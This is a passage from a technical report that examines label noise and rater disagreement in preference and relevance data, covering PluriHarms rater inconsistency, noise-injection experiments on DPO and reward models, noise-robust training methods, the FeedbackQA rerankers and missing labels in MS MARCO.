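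PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but the researchers considered three of its seven pairs to be the same request in different words. Workers' scores for the two requests in these pairs differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One worker gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about boron levels.

The reactor example may partly reflect a real difference between the two versions. The first, which includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", had an average score of 80, while the second, which is about maximising power output, averaged 65. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app are a fairer test. Their averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of workers gave them scores more than 30 points apart.

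### Inconsistent raters and milder harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters judged content to be less harmful. For this they used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated questions. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. The researchers then calculated how much each worker's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same worker's ratings:

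inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a worker's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or missing preferences. Workers with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between the ratio and a worker's average rating was −0.65.

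The paper doesn't establish why. Careless clicking could be one reason. It pulls a worker's average towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the average if attentive workers rate most prompts above the middle. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among workers who passed attention checks.

The ratio itself may also contribute to the correlation. Suppose there are 20 prompts of increasing severity, and one theme consists of the ten worst. A strict worker gives 100 to the 15 worst prompts and 0 to the other five, while a lenient worker gives 100 to the five worst and 0 to the rest. Both apply a fixed standard consistently. The strict worker's ratio is 0 because every prompt in the theme gets the same score. The lenient worker splits the theme evenly and gets a ratio of about 1.4, which wrongly suggests that this worker is less consistent than someone rating at random.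 Real themes also contain mild prompts, so the example doesn't show how much of the correlation the ratio causes.

The paper's abstract reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. However, the 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the workers, so removing one half would move the overall average by only half that, or about 6.6 points.

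For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of workers changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the figure in the abstract. The paper gives no comparison with removing a random half, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes are due to removing the less consistent workers and how many to the smaller pool.

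### Disagreement as noise or as information

Some developers discard data when raters disagree. The publishers of HelpSteer2 left pairs with high disagreement out of the public release, according to Zhang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues' training method also leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. The case for this is that a split vote provides little information about which answer is better, and some of the votes are probably mistakes.

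Li and colleagues object that averaging such votes hides legitimate differences in values. They cite a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank for the related point that a simple split into harmful and harmless doesn't suit a world where people disagree about harm. In their data, workers who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal workers gave lower ones. But workers' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

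Where raters disagree may matter more than how much they disagree on average. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement on prompts of medium to high severity, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. A developer who drops disputed items loses the cases in which a safety filter most needs guidance. A scorer trained on the remaining items will still score these cases, based on what it learned from easier ones.

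Majority labels cause a different problem because they leave out how much the raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Even training on every individual vote did not solve this.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a paper on modelling disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators. It separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. People who hold a systematic minority view should repeat it when asked again, which suggests that contradicting oneself is a better sign of error than differing from others.

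### Self-contradiction as a test for error

The proposal works well against random clicking. Careful workers whose standard differs from the majority's can look like random clickers when a client compares them with the majority. Repeating questions separates the two groups, because a worker with a firm standard gives the same answer again, while a random clicker does so only half the time.

A fairly small number of repeats is enough to catch most random clickers. Suppose a client repeats 20 pairs and keeps only workers who make the same choice on at least 15. About 98% of random clickers will fail. A careful worker who makes the same choice 85% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per worker, with at least 20 other items between the first and second showing. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

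The test is less informative when the choice is close. A careful worker who would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of repeats, almost as often as someone clicking at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such variation can reflect a real but weak preference. A client who wants to judge workers should repeat pairs with a clear difference in quality, because contradictions on other pairs may reflect the pair more than the worker.

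The test also misses any error that a worker makes twice. Someone who always answers "yes", reads the scale upside down or trusts confident falsehoods can be perfectly consistent. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer can be too, if the chatbot gives the same answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated items don't reveal workers who have their own consistent idea of what "helpful" means. Finding these faults requires checkable facts, expert labels or written reasons.

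The PluriHarms filter is a poor test of the proposal because its inconsistency ratio doesn't measure self-contradiction directly. The remaining labels are more accurate if the workers it removes give random answers, but if those workers are merely lenient, the filter discards their opinions as a majority vote would. Asking the same 100 workers to rate some of the prompts again would show which is true.

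## Experiments that add noise to training data

To measure how much wrong labels harm a model, researchers take labels that they treat as correct, corrupt a known share of them, and train the same model on each version. An audit can show that some labels are probably wrong, but it can't measure their effect on the model. The correct labels usually come from an existing dataset or from a "gold" scorer, a large reward model whose scores are treated as correct.

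Researchers then measure accuracy, win rate or both. Accuracy is the share of test pairs without added noise in which the trained scorer gives the better answer the higher score. Win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, usually another model, prefers the trained policy's answer to a comparison answer. If the comparison answer comes from the same policy before preference training, a win rate of 50% means the training did not improve the policy's answers.

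### Win rates under rising noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each task, they trained a gold scorer with 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight answers to every prompt, and the gold scorer labelled random pairs of them. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model on the labelled pairs with DPO. The gold scorer then compared the model's answers after DPO with its answers before.

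The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways. The table shows how often a label flips when the gold scores of two summaries are close and when they are far apart. These rates are calculated from the settings for an overall noise rate of 20%.

| Kind of noise | How it arises | Flips at a gap of 0.2 | Flips at a gap of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Every label flips with the same probability | 20% | 20% |
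| Stochastic | The label follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap divided by 0.9 | 44% | 3% |
| Gaussian | Each score gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1.55 before the comparison | 46% | 9% |

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half with completely random labels.

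The arithmetic of flipped labels predicts this shape. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 5% shrinks the majority's lead over an even split by a tenth. Raising it from 40% to 45% halves the lead, and the model then needs about four times as many labels to learn equally well. With a larger dataset, win rates should therefore collapse at a higher noise level. Gao and colleagues cite a study that found 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were noisy. In their experiment, 19% noise does fairly little harm, but 37% is close to the range where win rates fall steeply.

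At equal rates, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion is too general, because all three kinds leave the better answer in every pair with a more than even chance of winning, so enough labels would always reveal the right order. None of them makes long or confident answers win more often than they should.

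Gao and colleagues' noise rate also includes some choices that aren't errors. If the divisor in the stochastic version is 1, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly for raters whose preferences match the gold scores. Under their settings, just over 20% of such labels for summaries and just under 30% for dialogues would count as noise, because even careful raters often disagree about pairs with similar scores.

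The researchers tried two standard ways to limit overfitting: a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a higher dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training. Neither helped in general. Discarding pairs with similar gold scores worked better. This filter raised win rates under stochastic and Gaussian noise, whose errors cluster in those pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data, but it didn't help against random flips. It also relied on the gold scorer's noise-free scores, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the noisy labels, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what filtering could achieve.

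### Shifted and random grades

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise in labels that record how strong a preference is. They used HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Their loss function uses learned thresholds to divide the gap between the two answers' scores into these seven levels, so a small gap corresponds to a tie and a larger one to a slight preference.

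The researchers altered the labels in two ways. A "systematic shift" moved a label one level up or down with equal probability, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of test pairs on which random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Share of labels damaged | Shifted: RewardBench | Shifted: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
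| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.647 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Shifting every label by one step had almost no effect. One reason is that a one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but cannot reverse a preference.

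Replacing half of the labels at random reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer. Afsharrad and colleagues give no error bars. Accuracy on RewardBench rises from 0.808 to 0.846 when the share of shifted labels increases from 75% to 100%, and better labels can't explain that rise. If chance alone can produce a difference of 0.04, the harm from random labels is clear only when at least 50% of them are replaced.

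Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the shifts, but the shifts went in both directions equally often, so there was little consistent bias to absorb. They also did not train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same damaged labels, and it might have performed just as well.

A shift in one direction can also be harmless if it applies equally to every answer, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between grades. Suppose a careful worker gives the two Moon answers a 4 and a 2. A more generous worker who adds one grade to everything gives them a 5 and a 3, so the difference is still 2. But a worker who adds two grades only to answers that sound learned raises the second answer to a 4, and the better answer no longer scores higher. This habit shifts comparisons between learned-sounding and plain answers in favor of the learned-sounding ones.

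Even a uniform shift in grades can cause problems in some settings. If a generous worker grades one answer and a strict worker grades the other, their biases don't cancel when the grades are compared. A generous worker also can't give more than a 5, so good and excellent answers get the same grade. Generous grading also lets more bad answers through a filter that removes those graded below 3, even though a reranker trained on the same grades would order the answers correctly.

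### Training methods for noisy labels

Several recent training methods try to reduce the effect of wrong labels without asking workers for new ones. They differ in how they treat a suspicious label and in what the developer must add:

| Method | Treatment of a suspicious label | What the developer must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric loss | It loses influence as the scorer becomes more confident in the opposite choice | Nothing |
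| Instance-dependent correction (FA-DPO) | It loses influence, or counts in reverse, according to a predicted flip rate | Features that predict where errors occur |
| Optimal transport (SelectiveRM) | Training leaves it out if it conflicts with the scores of similar answers | An estimate of the share of wrong labels |
| Optimal transport with clean labels (CleanRM) | Training corrects it with flip rates estimated for that item | A small set of verified labels |

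### Symmetric losses

One symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, 1 − P, where P is the probability the scorer gives to the recorded choice. It differs from ordinary training in how strongly each label pushes the scores. In ordinary training the strength is 1 − P, so a label to which the scorer gave a probability of 1% pushes with almost full strength, 0.99. Under the sigmoid loss the strength is P × (1 − P), which is about 0.01 for that same label and 0.25 when the scorer is undecided. This protects the scorer from isolated errors, but a scorer that has become confident in a mistake barely responds to correct labels.

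Nishimori and colleagues first tested the idea on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually winning. They flipped labels uniformly and trained for a hundred passes over the data, which gives a network many chances to memorise the flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85.6% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, the figures were 58.3% and 68.8%.

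They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue data, this time with only one pass. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table shows the win rates on UltraFeedback.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
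| Label smoothing | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO (corrected loss) | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. However, it was already 3.0 points better without added flips, so more than half of the advantage may not come from the flips. That part could reflect errors already present in UltraFeedback, or the loss may suit this task. On Anthropic's data, the advantage grew from 1.3 points to 2.5.

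Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, although the researchers set it to the true flip rate. The corrected loss restores the size of score gaps when there are many labels, but uniform flips don't change which answer scores higher. Each pair had one noisy label and training made a single pass over the data, so there was probably little memorisation to prevent and too little data for the correction to help.

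These win rates measure something different from those in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the declines may not be as mild as they look by comparison. Nishimori and colleagues compared the policy with fixed reference answers, and it would have won some of those comparisons without any preference training. A fall from 60.3% to 55.5% could therefore mean that noise removed most of the gain from that training, or only a little of it.

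### Flips that depend on the answers

Xu and colleagues made label errors depend on the content of each pair of answers. They used a small, randomly initialised model to compute a flip probability from features such as the answers' length, and reversed the label of every pair whose probability exceeded 80%. They adjusted this model so that between 10% and 40% of the labels were reversed. Certain kinds of pairs therefore always had the wrong label.

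Their own method, FA-DPO, predicts how likely each pair's label is to have been flipped and corrects the loss to match. It begins with a warm-up phase, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the early policy can help identify labels that don't fit. Training then alternates between the flip model and the policy. The table shows win rates against the model the policy started from when 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback were wrong. DPO and its variant SimPO are ordinary methods, and the next three were designed for noisy labels.

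| Training method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 64.4% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| SimPO | 55.8% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Label smoothing | 67.1% | 56.1% | 34.6% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 55.9% | 36.7% |
| ROPO | 67.3% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| FA-DPO | 69.8% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

None of the three existing robust methods (label smoothing, robust DPO and ROPO) beat ordinary DPO on all three models. Robust DPO did worse than DPO on two of them, and on Mistral-7B ordinary SimPO beat all three robust methods. Label smoothing and robust DPO apply the same correction to every pair, so they can't target the kinds of pairs whose labels are wrong. ROPO gives less weight to labels that conflict with the policy's confident predictions, but if a whole kind of pair has wrong labels, the policy may learn to predict those labels. On Mistral-7B, every method except FA-DPO produced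 a policy that lost more often than it won against its starting point.

Robust methods can outperform ordinary ones when the noise depends on content. On HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset with a large quality gap between the two answers, Pythia-1B trained with 10% of labels flipped won 82.8% of comparisons after robust DPO and 34.1% after ordinary DPO. With unflipped labels, ordinary DPO won 87.0%. Measuring how much of this drop comes from the dependence on content would require a run with the same number of uniform flips.

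The HH_Golden result also shows why researchers should measure both ranking accuracy and win rate. After ordinary training with 10% flips, the policy's implied scores still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, although its own answers usually lost. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, ordinary DPO ranked only 51.9% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, but its answers won 64.4% of the time.

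FA-DPO's accuracy was far more stable. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, it ranked 70.8% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 73.1% with no added flips. The test favours FA-DPO, though, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of feature-based model that FA-DPO fits. They gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the task harder, but real errors may depend on things that no such feature measures, such as a false claim in the last sentence of a response.

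The length features also fail to capture the most familiar bias, a preference for longer answers. They record the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. Two pairs with the same lengths therefore get the same predicted flip rate, whether the better answer is longer or shorter. Workers who favour long answers make errors only when the shorter answer is better. To correct for these errors, FA-DPO would need a feature that shows which answer is longer. The simulated flips also did not depend on which answer was longer, so the experiment did not test a preference for length.

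### Leaving out inconsistent labels

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, assumes that similar answers should get similar labels. It works on single answers with a label of "high" or "low" quality instead of preference pairs. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the scorer being trained predicts a score for each answer. The program then matches recorded labels with predicted scores. The cost of a match is

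cost = distance in meaning between the two answers + mismatch between the label and the predicted score

Optimal transport matches items so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The ordinary version has to use every label, including wrong ones, while SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share, such as 80%, and trains only on those matches. If the scorer gives high scores to ten very similar answers but one of them is labeled "low", that label has no good match nearby, and training will probably skip it.

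Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and left the test labels unchanged. They compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods for handling noisy labels, most of which came from image classification. The table shows the share of variation in the test labels that each scorer explained.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Forward correction | Best competing method | SelectiveRM |
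| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 8.7% | 11.6% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 39.5% | 40.9% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.2% | 66.8% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

SelectiveRM clearly outperformed ordinary training, but its advantage over the best competing method, ILDE, was much smaller. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. On HelpSteer, a version that could skip labels but did not use meaning explained 27.9% of the variation, compared with 25.9% for a version that used meaning but had to match every label.

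The main tests trained only a small network on top of an existing reward model. The reward model already contained information about good and bad answers, which makes wrong labels easier to recognise. The method also worked on top of general language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't depend entirely on this advantage.

Pan and colleagues also used the scorers as reward models and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the safety of the resulting policies. The gains were smaller. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 for one based on LLaMA2-7B.

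The method works best when the share of labels it keeps is close to the true share of correct labels, which a developer usually doesn't know. Like Cleanlab, it can't detect errors that form a consistent pattern, and it may discard the labels of the few workers who chose correctly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise which imitates clean patterns could defeat the method. They mention only adversarial cases, but ordinary biases that workers share could have the same effect.

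### Calibrating with a few clean labels

The labels alone can't distinguish a shared error from a sincere preference. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore add a small set of clean labels, which they suggest collecting through expert audits or repeated annotation. Their method estimates two error rates for every answer x: μ(x), the probability that workers mark it as bad if it is good, and ν(x), the probability that they mark it as good if it is bad. From a recorded label r, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", it calculates a corrected label:

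corrected label = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

Suppose workers always recognise good answers of a certain type but also mark 80% of the bad ones as good, because the falsehoods sound convincing. For a bad answer, μ is 0, ν is 0.8 and the average recorded label is 0.8. The average corrected label is (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0, which is right even though most workers were wrong. A correction that uses a single flip rate below 50% for all answers could not produce this result.

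CleanRM finds the rates by using optimal transport to compare the corrected labels with the clean ones. A match has a low penalty if the two answers have similar meanings and similar labels, and training adjusts the rates to minimize the total penalty. The reward model then learns from the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using each answer's own rates. Pan and colleagues prove that this gives the same average loss as clean labels would if the rates are right and μ(x) + ν(x) is always below 1. They also report that CleanRM outperforms existing methods for noisy labels and leads to better policies.

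The result depends heavily on the clean set. If it contains no convincing falsehoods of the relevant type, the method has to infer their error rate from less similar answers. In the example, estimating the error rate at 0.7 instead of 0.8 would raise the average corrected label for the bad answer from 0 to 0.33. Repeated annotation may not produce clean labels, because five workers who believe the same falsehood will all make the same error.

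Choosing a set of clean labels also means choosing whose preferences count as correct. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They assume the true preference is for practical help and count a choice of reassurance as a wrong label. Under this report's definitions for crowd ratings, that choice is disagreement rather than error. A reward model calibrated on such labels would learn the preferences of the people who produced the clean set.

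### Simulated errors and real errors

Researchers often flip labels uniformly because this is easy to do and fits the mathematical guarantees. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are different. For example, raters confuse similar answers more often than distinct ones. Gao and colleagues made close pairs noisier, but this misses another pattern, which is that workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments overlooked factual errors most often in confident answers. To imitate this, researchers would have to flip labels only where the worse answer sounds more confident, which requires knowing which answers contain errors.

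A further problem is that models, rather than people, supplied many of the judgements these experiments treat as correct. Language models produced the original labels in UltraFeedback, and models judged the policies in all the experiments that reported win rates. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same gold scorer labelled the training pairs and judged the results. This measures how well a policy learns one model's preferences. It is useful for comparing noise rates, but it doesn't show whether people would like the answers. If the judge scores long answers higher, a policy that has learned the same bias will win more often.

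Existing errors in a dataset also distort the measurements. Suppose 20% of the original labels are wrong at random and researchers flip a random 20% of all labels. Some flips correct existing errors, so the true error rate becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, not 20% or 40%. If the test labels have the same 20% error rate, a perfect scorer gets only 80% accuracy, and a real ten-point drop in accuracy appears as a six-point drop.

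Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with clearer data, but that makes the task less realistic. Before flipping labels, Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores, leaving 42,400 of 61,100. Wrong labels are easier to detect in the remaining pairs because one answer is clearly better. Real raters probably make many of their mistakes on the pairs the researchers removed.

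In a more direct test, crowdworkers and experts would label the same pairs, and researchers would train one scorer on each set of labels. The difference between the scorers would include the effects of carelessness, shared biases and copied answers in their natural proportions, with no need to simulate them. It would also include the effects of sincere disagreement between the two groups, so researchers would need to repeat questions or ask for written reasons to tell how much of the difference comes from error.

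## Rerankers trained on crowd feedback

FeedbackQA is a dataset of crowdworkers' opinions on answers to questions about Covid-19. Li, Sharma and colleagues built it for *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022) to test whether feedback could improve a question-answering system already in use. They collected about 3,000 passages and 28,000 questions, mostly from public health websites in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States and from the World Health Organization. For each of the five sources, they trained a retriever, a model that scores every passage in a collection by how well it seems to answer a question.

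Crowdworkers then saw a question with the retriever's top two passages. Three workers rated each pair of question and passage "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad", and wrote a short explanation. They had to pass a rating test first and earned $0.40 per judgement. This produced 9,434 feedback samples. The researchers collected none for the Canadian questions, to test whether the feedback helped on a source that nobody had rated.

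The setup only simulates a live system. Crowdworkers had written the questions in advance to fit particular passages, so the raters did not need the answers themselves.

### From three ratings to a ranking

The reranker is a separate model that predicts how workers' ratings of a passage would divide among the four grades. Its training target is the recorded split of ratings rather than the majority's choice, so if two workers chose "excellent" and one chose "good", the target is 2/3 "excellent" and 1/3 "good". Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and recorded shares, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more.

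When a new question arrives, the retriever picks its top five passages and the reranker scores each one. The system adds the two models' outputs:

final score = retriever's probability that the passage is the right one + reranker's probability of "excellent"

Li and colleagues also tried the average predicted grade, but the probability of "excellent" worked better. Using that probability makes the reranker insensitive to confusion about weak answers but quite sensitive to differences in standards at the top of the scale. A worker who confuses "bad" with "could be improved" doesn't change the share of "excellent" ratings, but a strict worker who gives a "good" where others would give an "excellent" lowers it by 1/3. The same strictness would lower an average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by only 1/9.

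### Accuracy with and without feedback

Accuracy here is the share of test questions for which the system ranks the right passage first, averaged over the five sources. The workers had rated answers from a retriever built on the language model BERT. The researchers also added the rerankers to a stronger retriever, built on BART, whose answers nobody had rated.

| Reranker | BERT retriever | BART retriever |
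| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.75% | 67.42% |
| Trained on the original questions and passages, without ratings | 65.98% | 68.33% |
| Trained on the feedback | 66.59% | 69.12% |
| Trained on both | 67.97% | 70.10% |

Because any second model might improve the ranking, the researchers also trained a reranker without ratings, treating the right passage as "excellent" and randomly chosen passages as "bad". The reranker trained on feedback beat it by 0.6 points with BERT, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.8 points with BART. Adding the feedback to the original data raised accuracy by 2.0 points with BERT and 1.8 with BART, which gives a better idea of what the ratings contribute.

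The feedback also raised BART's accuracy on Canadian questions from 82.49% to 84.38%, so the reranker had learned something about good answers that carried over to a new source.

The deployed BERT system's apparent drop in accuracy on the WHO questions, from 81.19% to 77.05%, is almost certainly a mistake in the paper. The test results for BERT without a reranker, including the 81.19%, are identical for all five sources to the appendix's results on the validation set, a separate set of questions for comparing versions of a model. The 81.19% can't have come from the test set. All the other WHO test results correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 549, which fits 183 questions in each of three runs, but 445 correct answers would give 81.06% and 446 would give 81.24%. An score of 246 out of 303 does give 81.19%, and a total of 303 also fits every other WHO result on the validation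 set.

The apparent fall is therefore based on scores from two different sets of questions. On the validation set alone, the feedback reranker raised WHO accuracy from 81.19% to 85.15%, and average accuracy from 64.75% to 68.91%. The reported overall gain of 1.84 points for BERT also mixes the two sets, and is probably too low because the BART retriever scored 1.3 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. The problem does not affect the BART comparisons or comparisons between rerankers.

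### The effect of reversed ratings

Li and colleagues did not test how wrong ratings affect the reranker, but they warned that real feedback could be noisy and open to attack. A small example shows how much a few ratings can matter. Suppose the retriever gives the right passage a probability of 0.45 and a wrong passage 0.35. Two of three workers rate the right passage "excellent", and none give the wrong passage that rating. The reranker reproduces these shares exactly, and some workers then reverse their judgements of which passage is excellent.

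| Ratings reversed on each passage | Right passage | Wrong passage | Lead of the right passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 + 0.67 = 1.12 | 0.35 + 0.00 = 0.35 | 0.77 |
| One | 0.45 + 0.33 = 0.78 | 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45 | 0.35 + 0.67 = 1.02 | −0.57 |

One worker who reverses both ratings cancels out the feedback, so the order depends on the retriever alone. With a second such worker, the wrong passage ranks first.

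In use, however, the reranker mostly scores questions that nobody has rated. It predicts their ratings from patterns in thousands of other judgements, where isolated errors largely average out. If workers reverse 20% of their judgements at random, the average share of "excellent" falls from 0.67 to 0.60 for passages like the right one and rises from 0 to 0.20 for passages like the wrong one. The right passage still leads by 0.40. A reranker that memorises its training ratings will give results closer to those in the table, and the 40 passes over the data used for FeedbackQA leave plenty of opportunity for memorisation.

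Learning from other items doesn't correct rating errors that depend on the content. In one FeedbackQA example, the question was about restrictions on travellers landing in the United States, and the retrieved passage explained how pilots report sick passengers. The passage shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. Suppose that half of all workers skim and rate such passages "excellent". A retriever tends to make the same mistake, so suppose it gives the wrong passage 0.55 and the right one 0.35. With careful ratings, the reranker would correct the retriever, and the right passage would lead by 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. With the skimmers' ratings, the wrong passage would gain another 0.50 and lead by 0.03. Feedback is most useful where it contradicts the retriever, so the most harmful rating errors are those the retriever also makes.

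### Missing labels in search data

Workers judged every passage in FeedbackQA's feedback data, but datasets for training search engines are much less complete. One of the most widely used, MS MARCO, contains real questions from the search engine Bing and about 8.8 million passages. For each question, human assessors saw a few passages found by an existing search system and marked the relevant ones. According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021), 94% of the nearly 7,000 questions in one of MS MARCO's evaluation sets have only one passage marked as relevant.

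A reranker also has to learn what a bad passage looks like. Developers usually take unlabelled passages that a search system ranks highly and treat them as irrelevant. These are called hard negatives because they look similar to a good answer, but many of them are good answers. *RocketQA* (2020), which introduced a method for training retrievers, reports a manual check of the top unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions, which found that about 70% were relevant. For example, one question asks for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon. Both the labelled passage and the top unlabelled passage name the Thompson test, but ordinary training would count the unlabelled one as irrelevant.

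This is a missing label rather than a worker's mistake. Nobody judged the passage, and the developer filled the gap with "irrelevant". Gold questions, accuracy weights and repeated questions can't find missing labels, because there is no worker's rating to check.

Missing labels also harm a reranker differently from flipped labels. Suppose that 70% of relevant passages lack a label, regardless of their content, and that assessors never mark an irrelevant passage as relevant. Relevant passages then have an average label of 0.3, and irrelevant ones have 0. A reranker with enough data would still rank relevant passages higher, whereas flipping 70% of labels in both directions would reverse the order.

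In practice, labels are probably not missing at random, because assessors judged only what an existing search system had found. A passage that answers the question in different words was less likely to reach them. Suppose a complete answer in different words has a 10% chance of being labelled relevant, and a partial answer that repeats the question's words has a 30% chance. A reranker trained on these labels would learn to rank the partial answer above the complete one.

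*RocketQA* indicates how large the damage can be, though for a retriever rather than a reranker. It measures performance as the average of 1/rank for the first labelled passage, counting only the top ten results and multiplying by 100. The retriever scored 33.3 when the irrelevant examples came only from other questions' passages, but 26.0 with unchecked hard negatives. The researchers then kept only the hard negatives that a reranker confidently classified as irrelevant, and the score rose to 36.4, which suggests that hard negatives help if they really are irrelevant.

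The reranker that did this checking was trained on MS MARCO's incomplete labels. Its examples of irrelevant passages came at random from the top 1,000 passages for each question, and most of those probably were irrelevant. When the researchers checked its confident judgements by hand, more than 90% were correct.

FeedbackQA shows a hint of the same problem. When Li and colleagues trained the reranker without ratings, it did slightly worse with the retriever's top passages as "bad" examples than with random ones. Some of those top passages may well have answered the question.

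Missing labels distort a reranker's evaluation as well as its training. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, crowdworkers compared the labelled passage with the top result of a modern neural ranking system and preferred the system's result more often. By their judgement, a system that always ranked the labelled passage first would score perfectly but give users worse results than the neural system. FeedbackQA's accuracy measure has a similar weakness because it counts only one passage per question as correct, even if another answers the question equally well.

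### Relabelling with language models

*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for missing labels, because judging millions of passages by hand would be expensive. The seven training datasets had about 680,000 questions in total. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, read almost every question with its hard negatives and flagged passages that seemed relevant, which cost about $300. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then checked the flagged cases, which cost about $3,000.

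GPT-4o found at least one relevant passage among the hard negatives for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO questions (67%), although the paper's text gives the figure as up to 56%. Of the datasets the researchers checked, SciDocsRR had the lowest rate, about 3%. They relabelled these passages as relevant and dropped questions with more than seven of them, because a question that so many passages answer is probably too vague.

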